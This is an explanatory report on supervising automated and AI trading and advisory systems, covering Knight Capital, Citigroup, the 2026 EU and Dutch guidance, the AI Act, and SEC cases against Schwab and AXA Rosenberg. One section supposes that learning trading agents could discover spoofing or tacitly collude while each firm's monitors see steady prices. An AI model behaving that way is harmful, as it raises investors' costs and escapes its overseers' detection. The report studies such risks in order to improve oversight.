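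The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

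In 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which started on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. An order marked "yes" started the new function on servers that had the new code, but started Power Peg on any server that didn't.

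Knight began installing the code on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the episode.

Knight had another chance to catch the mistake on the morning of the failure. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Even someone who did might not have understood the error, because Knight had stopped using the Power Peg function nine years earlier.

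### What Knight's staff could see

After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server processed 212 customer orders and sent out millions of child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders had been filled, but the router never received that information. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others and would have to buy them back.

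Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as trading started. But the positions were in an account that collected trades from several sources, including any that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so users had to remember them. It also fell behind and became inaccurate in heavy trading.

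The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the router. If the positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

Knight had no procedures for this kind of emergency. Its technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, and they began malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth. It was reasonable to suspect the newly installed software. According to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*, staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the cause.

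People outside the firm could also see the problem. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. A press report quoted on Slashdot puts the first call at about 9:35 and describes several more before the exchange decided to shut Knight off.

### What a five-minute stop would have saved

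The trading losses alone came to $457.6 million, or about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo Error Damage Apparent as Knight Releases Q3 Results*. At that rate, if someone had stopped the router after five minutes, around the time of the exchange's first call, Knight would have lost about $51 million, roughly $407 million less than it did.

That calculation assumes losses built up evenly, which they probably didn't. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. The excess peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater than usual. If Knight's positions grew in line with the extra volume, the first five minutes accounted for well under a ninth of the losses, and an early stop would have saved more than $407 million.

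The size of the positions also mattered. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's unwanted shares at a discount, and a smaller holding would probably have sold at a smaller discount. But trading volume is only a rough guide to the losses, because it includes everyone else's trades.

Knight's shares lost about three-quarters of their value in two days, based on the daily falls reported in The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). The firm survived by raising $400 million from investors in return for most of the company. The SEC's $12 million penalty was small by comparison.

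### The US market access rule

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The rule requires controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a pre-set financial limit. Brokers must also describe their controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's penalty was the first under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

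The financial limits have to apply before an order enters the market. Knight's monitoring screen recorded trades that had already happened, so it couldn't meet that requirement however closely people watched it.

When the rule came in, Knight reviewed its controls and decided that it complied. But it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

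An earlier accident should have prompted a broader review. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

### How Citigroup's order got through

Two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated the Citigroup accident. This account draws on the *Final Notice* (2024) that each published. The Prudential Regulation Authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety and soundness of banks and large investment firms.

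The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset some of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for working out such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly and typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,700.

The trader did check the order. One field on the screen should have shown the basket's true value, but a data feed was down and the system used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them, which resembles the weak form of automation bias.

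At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, which stop an order. The rest came from soft blocks, which the user can dismiss. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list.

A soft block on the value of the whole basket should have been the most useful warning, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the value couldn't be found. Anyone who scrolled through the list would still have seen hundreds of warnings about individual orders, many of which were worth more than the basket was supposed to be.

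A second pop-up then correctly showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". So missing data can't fully explain the mistake.

The table follows the basket through Citigroup's controls.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
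| Sent to the trading system after the trader clicked through | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each order separately, and only above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged about $1.3 billion, which was under the dollar limit. The trader had meant to enter orders averaging about $166,000.

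Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had none. Both regulators considered such a block the main safeguard against this kind of typing error, and it would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the accident.

The choice of trading algorithm limited the damage. The algorithm spread each order over the day to get close to the average market price, so it sold only $1.4 billion in about 14 minutes, less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

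### The staff who were supposed to be watching

Two teams at Citigroup were monitoring trading that morning, but neither alerted the trader. The staff who normally watched the firm's own orders were on leave, and at 8:48 a desk that usually handled clients' orders took over their monitoring.

Eight minutes later, 284 alerts appeared on that desk's monitoring system within six seconds. Each was for an order over $25 million, and the system showed that they all came from one trader. The desk didn't escalate them. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, phoning other trading desks and checking newswires to find the cause.

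The second team used software that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the first desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, it followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The risk screen should have shown that the desk stood to gain if shares rose, with an exposure of about $1.1 billion. Instead, it showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction that was growing quickly. The trader tried several times to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30.

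The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case. The PRA called the trader's error the immediate cause but held the firm responsible for the controls that should have stopped it. The PRA had been criticising those controls for years.

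### Why supervision failed differently

| | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Original mistake | New code missing from one server | Amount typed into the wrong field |
| Warnings before trading | 97 emails that staff didn't usually read | 711 messages in one pop-up, then a total of $196 billion |
| Time until trading stopped | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| First to notice the problem | Senior staff and the exchange | The trader |
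| Trading loss | $458 million | $48 million |
| Penalties | $12 million | £61.6 million |

Staff at Knight knew within minutes that something was wrong but couldn't tell what the system was doing. Paying closer attention after 9:30 would have done little good, and their attempted fix made the fault worse. They needed a way to stop the router without first understanding the problem.

At Citigroup, the system followed the trader's instructions and displayed warnings in two pop-ups. A more careful trader could have prevented the accident by reading either one, but Citigroup's safeguards depended too heavily on traders being careful.

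AI could make a failure like Knight's harder to diagnose. Knight's engineers were looking for a fault in code that people had written, and they still didn't find it in time. Staff may be even less able to explain a neural network's orders while it is trading.

### Soft blocks and alert fatigue

People who see many warnings that turn out not to matter tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. There were signs of it at Citigroup well before 2022. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up warning about price limits, and said that traders often received it because of problems with market data and limits. This time there was a real fault. A software update had wrongly applied clients' price limits to the bank's own trades, although the loss was minor.

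An internal audit in August 2020 found that nobody at Citigroup was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks, which are warnings they can dismiss, were appropriate. This included overrides in the system involved in the 2022 accident. The evidence that fatigue caused that accident is circumstantial, since the trader may simply have been in a hurry. But Citigroup's experience is still useful evidence because the experiments on wrong AI answers were too short to test for fatigue.

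Suppose a trader sees 20 warnings a day, and one warning in 5,000 indicates a serious mistake. Over a working year of 250 days, the trader will see 4,999 harmless warnings and one that matters. Dismissing a warning is almost always the right decision, so telling traders to be more careful is unlikely to work for long.

Showing fewer warnings and making the serious ones look different would help more. Citigroup's pop-up could have shown one line, instead of 711, stating that the basket was thousands of times larger than the desk's usual trades. A firm could also ask the trader to retype the total value, or require a second person's approval above a certain size. These steps would have to be rare, or people would start doing them without thinking too.

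Hard blocks don't rely on the trader's attention, but someone still has to set the limits, and staff can change them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. The traders didn't have the required approval and didn't know they needed it.

### The kill switch

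A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and stops it from trading. It is meant for problems that other controls have missed. The FCA requires firms that use algorithmic trading to have one and to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately.

Traders who spoke to Silver-Greenberg and colleagues were baffled that nobody at Knight had used a kill switch. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies when they passed profit-and-loss limits. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

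Without such guidance, staff have reason to hesitate before stopping a major broker's router, because doing so leaves customers' orders unfilled and the fault may turn out to be trivial. A rule agreed in advance makes the decision easier, and software can apply it faster than any person. The lessons for other brokers in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* include having controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

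The SEC gave the example of a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If Knight had set the router to stop whenever it bought or sold more shares than customers had ordered, the router could have shut down within seconds, even though nobody knew Power Peg was running.

A kill switch also has to work quickly once someone decides to use it. The Citigroup trader took about three and a half minutes to get from the first sign of trouble to a successful cancellation, a quarter of the time the algorithm spent selling. Stopping also doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought.

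### The cost of blocking too much

Blocking an order can also cause losses. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell 3.5 million shares in the same company at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled each other out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its limit of €20 million per order. Citigroup's staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and resubmitted the first part, but didn't notice the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The purchase on its own pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

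The hard blocks in 2022 also checked related orders separately. They cancelled 58 of the 349 orders and let the rest continue, which would have left the trader with an unbalanced basket even if the remaining orders had been the right size. Finding 58 orders that were far too large was also a good reason to doubt the other 291. A simple rule could cancel a whole basket when several of its orders hit hard blocks.

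Staff also face pressure to loosen blocks that interrupt legitimate trading. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share after its price moved by 5%. In March 2020, when COVID made markets unusually volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15%. The change was understandable at the time, but nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 accident, when the control suspended only eight of the trader's orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority concluded that a 5% threshold would have greatly reduced the amount sold.

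Removing checks that seem redundant can be risky as well. In January 2021, Citigroup's business staff asked for certain checks in its order router to be switched off because another system already performed them. A software bug switched off other controls at the same time. Four months later, the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, more than a million in total, and the exchange noticed before Citigroup did.

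A hard block set at a very high limit costs little because it rarely interrupts normal business. If each needless stop cost $20,000 in delays, the block would pay for itself as long as it prevented one $48 million loss for every 2,400 needless stops. The $20,000 figure is invented, but the block would still be worthwhile if the real cost were many times higher.

However, the $4 billion block that Citigroup added in London catches only the largest mistakes. It would have let through a basket of $3.9 billion, almost 70 times what the trader intended. Spread across the basket's 349 stocks, the average order would have been about $11 million, far below the new hard limit of $250 million per order. Unless some orders were too large for the usual trading volume in their stocks, stopping that mistake would still have depended on the trader heeding a soft block.

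## The 2026 standards for supervising AI on trading desks

Unlike Knight's router and Citigroup's order system, which followed fixed rules, a trading model that learns can change its behaviour from one week to the next without anyone rewriting its code or typing a wrong number. In early 2026, an industry body and two regulators published guidance on supervising such models. Their guidance differs on how well the people in charge need to understand why a model behaves as it does.

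The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is an industry body through which banks, investors and other market participants develop standards of good practice. Its *AI in Trading* (2026), published in February, draws on discussions with members and is not binding. FMSB wants every trading model to have named human owners. An agent that trades with little human input should have one person who owns the code and another who oversees the agent's use and risk. The people responsible also need alerts, a way to intervene and enough information to act in time.

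FMSB's members mostly use AI for parts of a larger system. A model might forecast prices or trading volumes, and conventional software then uses the forecast to place orders. In one of FMSB's case studies, a currency dealer uses a language model to turn news and central bank data into trading signals, but the model's output goes through several steps before it reaches the market. FMSB says humans supervise all current systems and can intervene.

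The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, describes less human involvement. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, also from February 2026, reports that some firms use neural networks and generative AI to produce signals that conventional algorithms turn into orders, "often directly with no human intervention". Both accounts can be true, because a trader who watches a system is supervising it even if nobody approves the orders, though as an observer rather than a human in the loop.

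In its exploratory report *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026), the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) holds firms fully accountable for their AI systems, however complex. It says every AI agent that can place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. If an agent creates other agents, they should inherit its regulatory status. The AFM says fully autonomous trading agents aren't widespread, and it wants supervisors to settle who is accountable for them before they become common.

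The AFM also surveyed 323 Dutch institutions and found that 53% used AI or intended to within a year (Regulation Tomorrow, *Use of AI by asset managers*, 2026). That figure combines current and planned use, so it doesn't show how many firms already let AI influence their trades.

### The EU rules on algorithmic trading

ESMA's non-binding briefing explains binding rules from MiFID II and from a more detailed regulation known as RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Neither specifically addresses AI. The AFM told Dutch firms on 1 April that it would build ESMA's expectations into its supervision, according to TradeInformer's *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight* (2026).

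The algorithmic trading rules apply when software decides any of an order's terms, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves each order. They don't cover software that only points out an opportunity, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade. A trader who manually entered every trade an AI tool suggested would therefore fall outside the rules, however little thought they gave to each one.

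Firms must test an algorithm before they use it and again after every material change. Their systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. ESMA recommends considering a new test when a firm retrains a machine-learning component, enters a new market or replaces a data supplier. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

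Each firm must assess its own compliance once a year. ESMA expects it to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether it complies, and give a clear rationale for its overall conclusion. The risk management function leads the assessment and senior management approves it. This should prevent another certificate as vague as Knight's. But a yearly review is slow for a model that updates itself every night, since about 250 versions could trade between assessments.

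The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time, to catch problems sooner. ESMA doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it thinks IT staff lack the power to challenge them. Independent monitors can still be distracted, as Citigroup's monitoring desk was.

A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. The contract should give the firm access to data and test records, and the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the supplier is outside the EU and has no EU authorisation, the EU firm is solely responsible.

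These conditions may be hard to meet with a general AI model from a large technology company. The AFM notes that some suppliers don't provide enough logs, version control or access to source data for a firm to reconstruct what happened. A supplier might also update its model without telling the firm, leaving the firm to trade on a version it had never tested.

### Explaining a model or checking its output

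RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how their firm's algorithms work. ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to "adequately explain" how AI affects their decisions, though it doesn't define "adequately".

Someone who knows why a model trades as it does has a better chance of predicting what it will do in conditions no test has covered. The AFM adds that firms find it harder to detect or stop bad behaviour in a model they can't explain, and harder to tell a regulator afterwards why the model placed a particular order.

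FMSB replies that attempts to explain complex models "will face practical limits". It may be impossible to trace a price back to its inputs, but a firm can still compare a forecast with what the market later did, and apply independent limits on price, order size and total exposure before the model's orders reach the market. FMSB's members would bear the cost of explaining their models, so they benefit from this conclusion. Still, the Wharton experiments showed that a convincing explanation can be wrong.

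An invented example can test the two approaches. A model sets a dealer's selling price for a corporate bond and updates itself every night. A control blocks any quote more than 50p from an outside reference price of £100. The quotes start to fall by 2p a day, and the dealer sells 100,000 bonds a day. It undercharges by £2,000 on the first day, £4,000 on the second and so on.

| Day | Gap from the reference price | Lost so far | Check that would first notice |
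|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12p | £42,000 | An alarm when the day's average quote is more than 10p out |
| 20 | 40p | £420,000 | A count of quotes within 10p of the limit |
| 21 | 42p | £462,000 | A committee that reviews the trend once a month |
| 26 | 52p | £650,000 | The 50p limit |

The real losses would probably be higher, because cheap quotes attract buyers. The limit prevents very bad prices but allows five weeks of slightly bad ones. ESMA expects firms to record how often their controls are triggered, and here the count would have stayed at zero until day 26. FMSB's approach therefore works only if the firm monitors the pattern of quotes as well as enforcing a limit on each one.

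*When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion article published by CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, similarly recommends shifting oversight "from trades to trajectories". Its example is a portfolio that gradually becomes too concentrated although no single trade breaches a limit. It proposes that an investment committee regularly review how often a system operates close to its limits, where people have overridden it and how its behaviour changes with the market.

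The article also warns of "governance drift", in which firms widen a system's limits to reduce overrides and never tighten them again. Citigroup did something similar with the control it loosened during the COVID volatility.

In the bond example, closeness to the limit is a late warning sign, and a monthly meeting is too infrequent. Software could check the trend every day, and the committee could decide what size of gap should raise an alarm. The right size depends on how much the average normally varies. If it often moves 15p for harmless reasons, people would soon dismiss an alarm set at 10p.

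A general understanding of the model probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because each night's 2p change could look reasonable by itself. An explanation is more useful after the alarm goes off, because the alarm shows that the model and the reference price disagree but not which is wrong. Some corporate bonds trade rarely, so the reference may be out of date and the model's price may correctly reflect bad news about the company. Or the model may have learned that low prices win more business. The dealer should keep the model running in the first case and stop it in the second.

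To narrow down the cause, the firm can keep the last version of the model it fully tested and give it the same data as the current one. If on day 6 the old version quotes £100 and the new one £99.88, the nightly updates have caused the drift, and they may have added up to the untested material change that ESMA warns about. If both versions quote £99.88, the cause lies in the data or the market. The AFM points out that a model's behaviour can drift in this way even when its code stays the same.

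To run this comparison, the firm must have saved its old models and their inputs. The AFM wants firms to record model versions, retraining, changes to a model's objective and human interventions. FMSB wants them to be able to reproduce a model's output under the same conditions. Such records let a firm replay a decision even if nobody can fully explain it.

In this example, checks on output are better than an explanation for finding the problem and limiting the loss, but not for deciding whether to trust the model again. A firm should stop the model from trading while looking for the explanation, which Knight didn't do with its router.

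Output checks are less useful when there is no later price to compare with the model's answer. In another FMSB case study, a system reads a dealer's notes, emails and trading records and recommends offering a client worse prices because the client has been trading less. FMSB accepts that the firm may be unable to say why the system changed a price or to show that it treats similar clients alike. FMSB recommends testing for bias and using staff who know the system's limits. But if a client asks why their price got worse, the firm owes them a reason, and statistics about average prices don't provide one.

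### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. Two of the uses listed in *Annex III*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are in finance: assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Investment advice and trading are not on the list. ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is currently excluded but notes that the list is subject to annual review.

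A system can still become high-risk because of something else it does. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the European Commission's guidelines say that if a system with a broad purpose has one high-risk function, the whole system counts as high-risk. A bank's assistant that recommended funds and also assessed customers for loans would probably count as high-risk for both uses.

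Article 14 of the Act deals directly with automation bias. Providers must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

The provision on automation bias has the modest aim of making reviewers aware of the problem. Awareness might help a reviewer who has never thought about it, but it does little for one with 50 recommendations to check in a morning. The provision doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers miss, which a firm could do by planting a few errors in the recommendations they check.

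These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including credit and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Most systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting Article 14. The delay didn't affect the Act's general duty to disclose the use of AI (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, 2026).

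Trading desks' duty to supervise AI still comes mainly from MiFID II and RTS 6. Those rules cover tests, limits and monitoring in more detail than the AI Act does, but they have no specific provision on reviewers who trust a system too much.

### When several firms' systems move together

These rules deal mainly with one firm at a time. FMSB considers a case in which two large dealers separately use learning agents to quote prices for the same corporate bonds. If both agents react to the same signal, they may withdraw their quotes at the same time, leaving investors with few buyers when they most need to sell. An agent may also mistake the effect of its own trades for news and trade even faster.

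Such an agent could even discover spoofing, the practice of placing orders to move the price with the intent to cancel them before they are filled. A firm can look for spoofing in its own records, but detecting that its model has learned not to compete with someone else's is much harder.

Suppose two dealers each earn 10p a bond and split sales of 100,000 bonds a day equally, so each makes £5,000. One cuts its margin to 8p, takes all the business for a day and makes £8,000. The next day its rival matches the cut, and from then on each makes £4,000. The first dealer gained £3,000 once but now makes £1,000 a day less than before, so by the fourth day of matched prices it is worse off than if it had never made the cut.

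A model that learns from experience may therefore stop cutting its prices. If its rival learns to do the same, their customers together keep paying an extra £2,000 a day, although the dealers never agreed on anything. Economists call this tacit collusion. No quote breaches a limit, and both firms' monitoring staff see steady prices and healthy profits.

FMSB argues that collusion between AI agents is in principle no different from collusion between two human traders. People can also learn to avoid a price war without discussing it. But investigators can question traders about their motives and search their messages, and neither method would reveal much about two models that had learned separately. The AFM warns that such collusion could widen the gap between buying and selling prices, making it more expensive for investors to trade.

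It is unclear how likely trading models are to learn to collude in practice. In the example, a third dealer could break the pattern by undercutting the other two, so the risk is greatest in markets with few competitors. The AFM expects AI to favour large firms that can afford the data and computing power, which would make such markets more common. FMSB considers the risk to the wider market limited for now because current systems aren't autonomous enough. Neither body reports a confirmed case of trading models learning to collude in a real market.

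In April 2025, an X account with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes, the S&P 500 index of large US companies swung from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, then fell back after the White House denied the story. The AFM presents this as an example of trading models reinforcing one another, but it doesn't show how much of the buying came from models. Human traders also had reason to react to the rumour.

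The AFM wants firms to test how their models behave when other models act in the same way. A firm could do this by running several copies of its own model in a simulated market. This would show whether the copies all sell at once, but not how the model would interact with a rival's model, which the firm has no right to inspect.

Regulators are better placed to compare orders from different firms. But the firms may operate in different countries and trade on several exchanges, so one national regulator may see only part of the pattern. A sponsor-of-record would show who is behind each agent, but nobody would clearly be at fault if every sponsor had followed the rules. The AFM therefore wants regulators to work with competition authorities and their counterparts abroad. It also asks whether authorities need new powers to intervene when the interaction between models disrupts a market.

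## US penalties over Schwab's robo-adviser and Two Sigma's models

The US has no law specific to AI in investment advice, but its markets regulator, the SEC, has penalised several firms over their models under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Section 206 of the Act forbids advisers to defraud their clients, and the Supreme Court has treated advisers as fiduciaries under it since 1963. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), which concerned a faulty computer model, describes the fiduciary duty as a duty to act in clients' best interests and to disclose all material facts fully and fairly.

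The SEC divides an adviser's fiduciary duty into care and loyalty. Care means giving advice that suits the client, based on a reasonable understanding of their circumstances. Loyalty means not putting the adviser's interests ahead of the client's. An adviser with a conflict of interest must remove it or explain it well enough for the client to give informed consent.

A firm that gives advice owes the duty even when it automates that advice, as SEC staff told robo-advisers in 2017. The firm can be liable even if nobody meant any harm, because part of section 206 covers negligence. A separate rule requires registered advisers to have written procedures for preventing violations, so the SEC can also act over weak controls on a model.

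Clients have much less power under the Act. They can sue to cancel an advisory contract and recover their fees, but they can't sue for their investment losses, so they depend heavily on the SEC. The firms in the three main cases here settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### How Schwab chose its clients' cash

Charles Schwab, one of the largest US brokers, launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015. Clients answered a questionnaire, and the robo-adviser assigned them a mix of funds and cash. Unlike most competitors, Schwab charged no advisory fee, but it required clients to hold a pre-set share of their portfolio in cash, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (2022) explains. The share ranged from about 6% to almost 30%.

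Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC found that Schwab had considered the revenue it needed from the service when it set the cash levels.

According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's official disclosures to clients attributed the cash share to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", but its own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab also advertised that clients would pay no advisory fees or hidden fees, but its internal models showed that when shares and other assets did better than cash, the cash would cost clients about as much as a typical robo-adviser's fee.

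Suppose a portfolio holds 10% in cash that earns 0.1% a year, while the rest earns 6%:

cost of the cash = cash share × (return on the rest − interest on the cash)

This is 0.10 × (6 − 0.1), or 0.59 percentage points a year. On $50,000, the client gives up $295 in the first year. Over 20 years at the same rates, the portfolio grows to about $143,400, compared with $160,400 if all of it had been invested.

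The client can lose much more than the firm earns. If the bank lends the cash at 2%, it keeps 1.9% on the tenth of the portfolio held in cash, or 0.19% of the whole portfolio. The client would then be better off paying an explicit fee of 0.19% and investing everything.

Cash also reduces clients' losses when markets fall. If the rest of the portfolio lost 20% in a year, the 10% in cash would save the client about two percentage points. Even in a year when markets rose slightly, Schwab's clients would do better than those of a robo-adviser that charged 0.3% and held no cash, as long as their other investments earned less than 3.1%.

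Schwab's portfolios were therefore not dominated products, so the dominance screen that the Bayreuth researchers proposed wouldn't have flagged them. But the protection that cash offers doesn't justify what Schwab told clients, because a cautious client can also reduce risk by holding more bonds, and the SEC compared portfolios with the same risk.

Clients could see how much cash they held, but they had no way of knowing that the amount reflected a business decision. To a client who trusted the questionnaire and the software, a 10% cash allocation seemed to be based on their own needs. A client who approved the portfolio was a human in the loop, but they didn't know the one fact that would have given them a reason to object.

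Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, including a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest. They had made the misleading statements from March 2015 to November 2018. Six days before the SEC announced the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action that clients had brought over the cash holdings (ThinkAdvisor, 2022).

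Schwab's later disclosures, printed with its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015 2018 Disclosures*, are far more open. They tell clients that the firm earns income from the cash and that the cash lowers performance "under certain market conditions", although the SEC had found that the cash would hurt clients under most conditions.

### The proposal that disclosure shouldn't be enough

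In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have stopped brokers and advisers from relying on disclosure to address this kind of conflict when they used predictive technology in dealing with investors. A firm would have had to determine whether the technology put its own interests ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate or neutralise that effect. Schwab could presumably still have earned money on cash under such a rule, but only if that income didn't influence how much of clients' portfolios it held in cash.

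The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar method that predicts or guides investment-related behaviour or outcomes, a definition critics thought broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The proposal also counted a conflict whenever the technology took the firm's interests into account at all, so firms would have had to examine many harmless tools. Opponents expected some firms to give up useful technology to avoid the work.

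Two of the five commissioners voted against the proposal. They and many firms argued that existing duties covered these conflicts, and that the law has long let clients accept a conflict once an adviser has explained it.

The objection about breadth is a good one. A rule limited to systems that recommend products or set allocations would have covered Schwab's robo-adviser but not most spreadsheets. The Schwab case also partly supports the second objection, because the SEC won $187 million without any new rule. But the settlement came more than seven years after the launch, and a duty to neutralise the conflict would have applied from the first day. The case for relying on disclosure is also weaker if customers ignore what is disclosed, as investors did in the Bayreuth experiment.

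The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. Advisers can therefore still deal with conflicts of interest in their software by disclosing them and getting consent, provided the advice remains in the client's best interests.

### The coding error that AXA Rosenberg hid

Schwab's software worked as the firm intended, but the software at the investment manager AXA Rosenberg had a fault, which a senior figure ordered staff to conceal.

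The firm managed institutions' money with a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part, the risk model, estimated the risks of different shares, and another, the optimiser, weighed those risks against the shares' prospects and built a portfolio. In April 2007, the firm began using a new version of the risk model, and two programmers made a mistake when they linked it to the optimiser.

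Some parts of the risk model reported figures as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them all to the same scale. A risk of 4%, for example, might be entered as 0.04 and treated as 0.04%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimiser therefore gave too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to one industry or country.

An employee discovered the error in June 2009 while comparing the model with its planned replacement, and wanted to fix it immediately. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, had written the original model. He told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it in place until the new version came out. When the employee asked whether to inform the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no.

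Clients were already complaining about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries. The firm blamed market volatility. At a board meeting that October, a director asked about the model's performance, and Rosenberg replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

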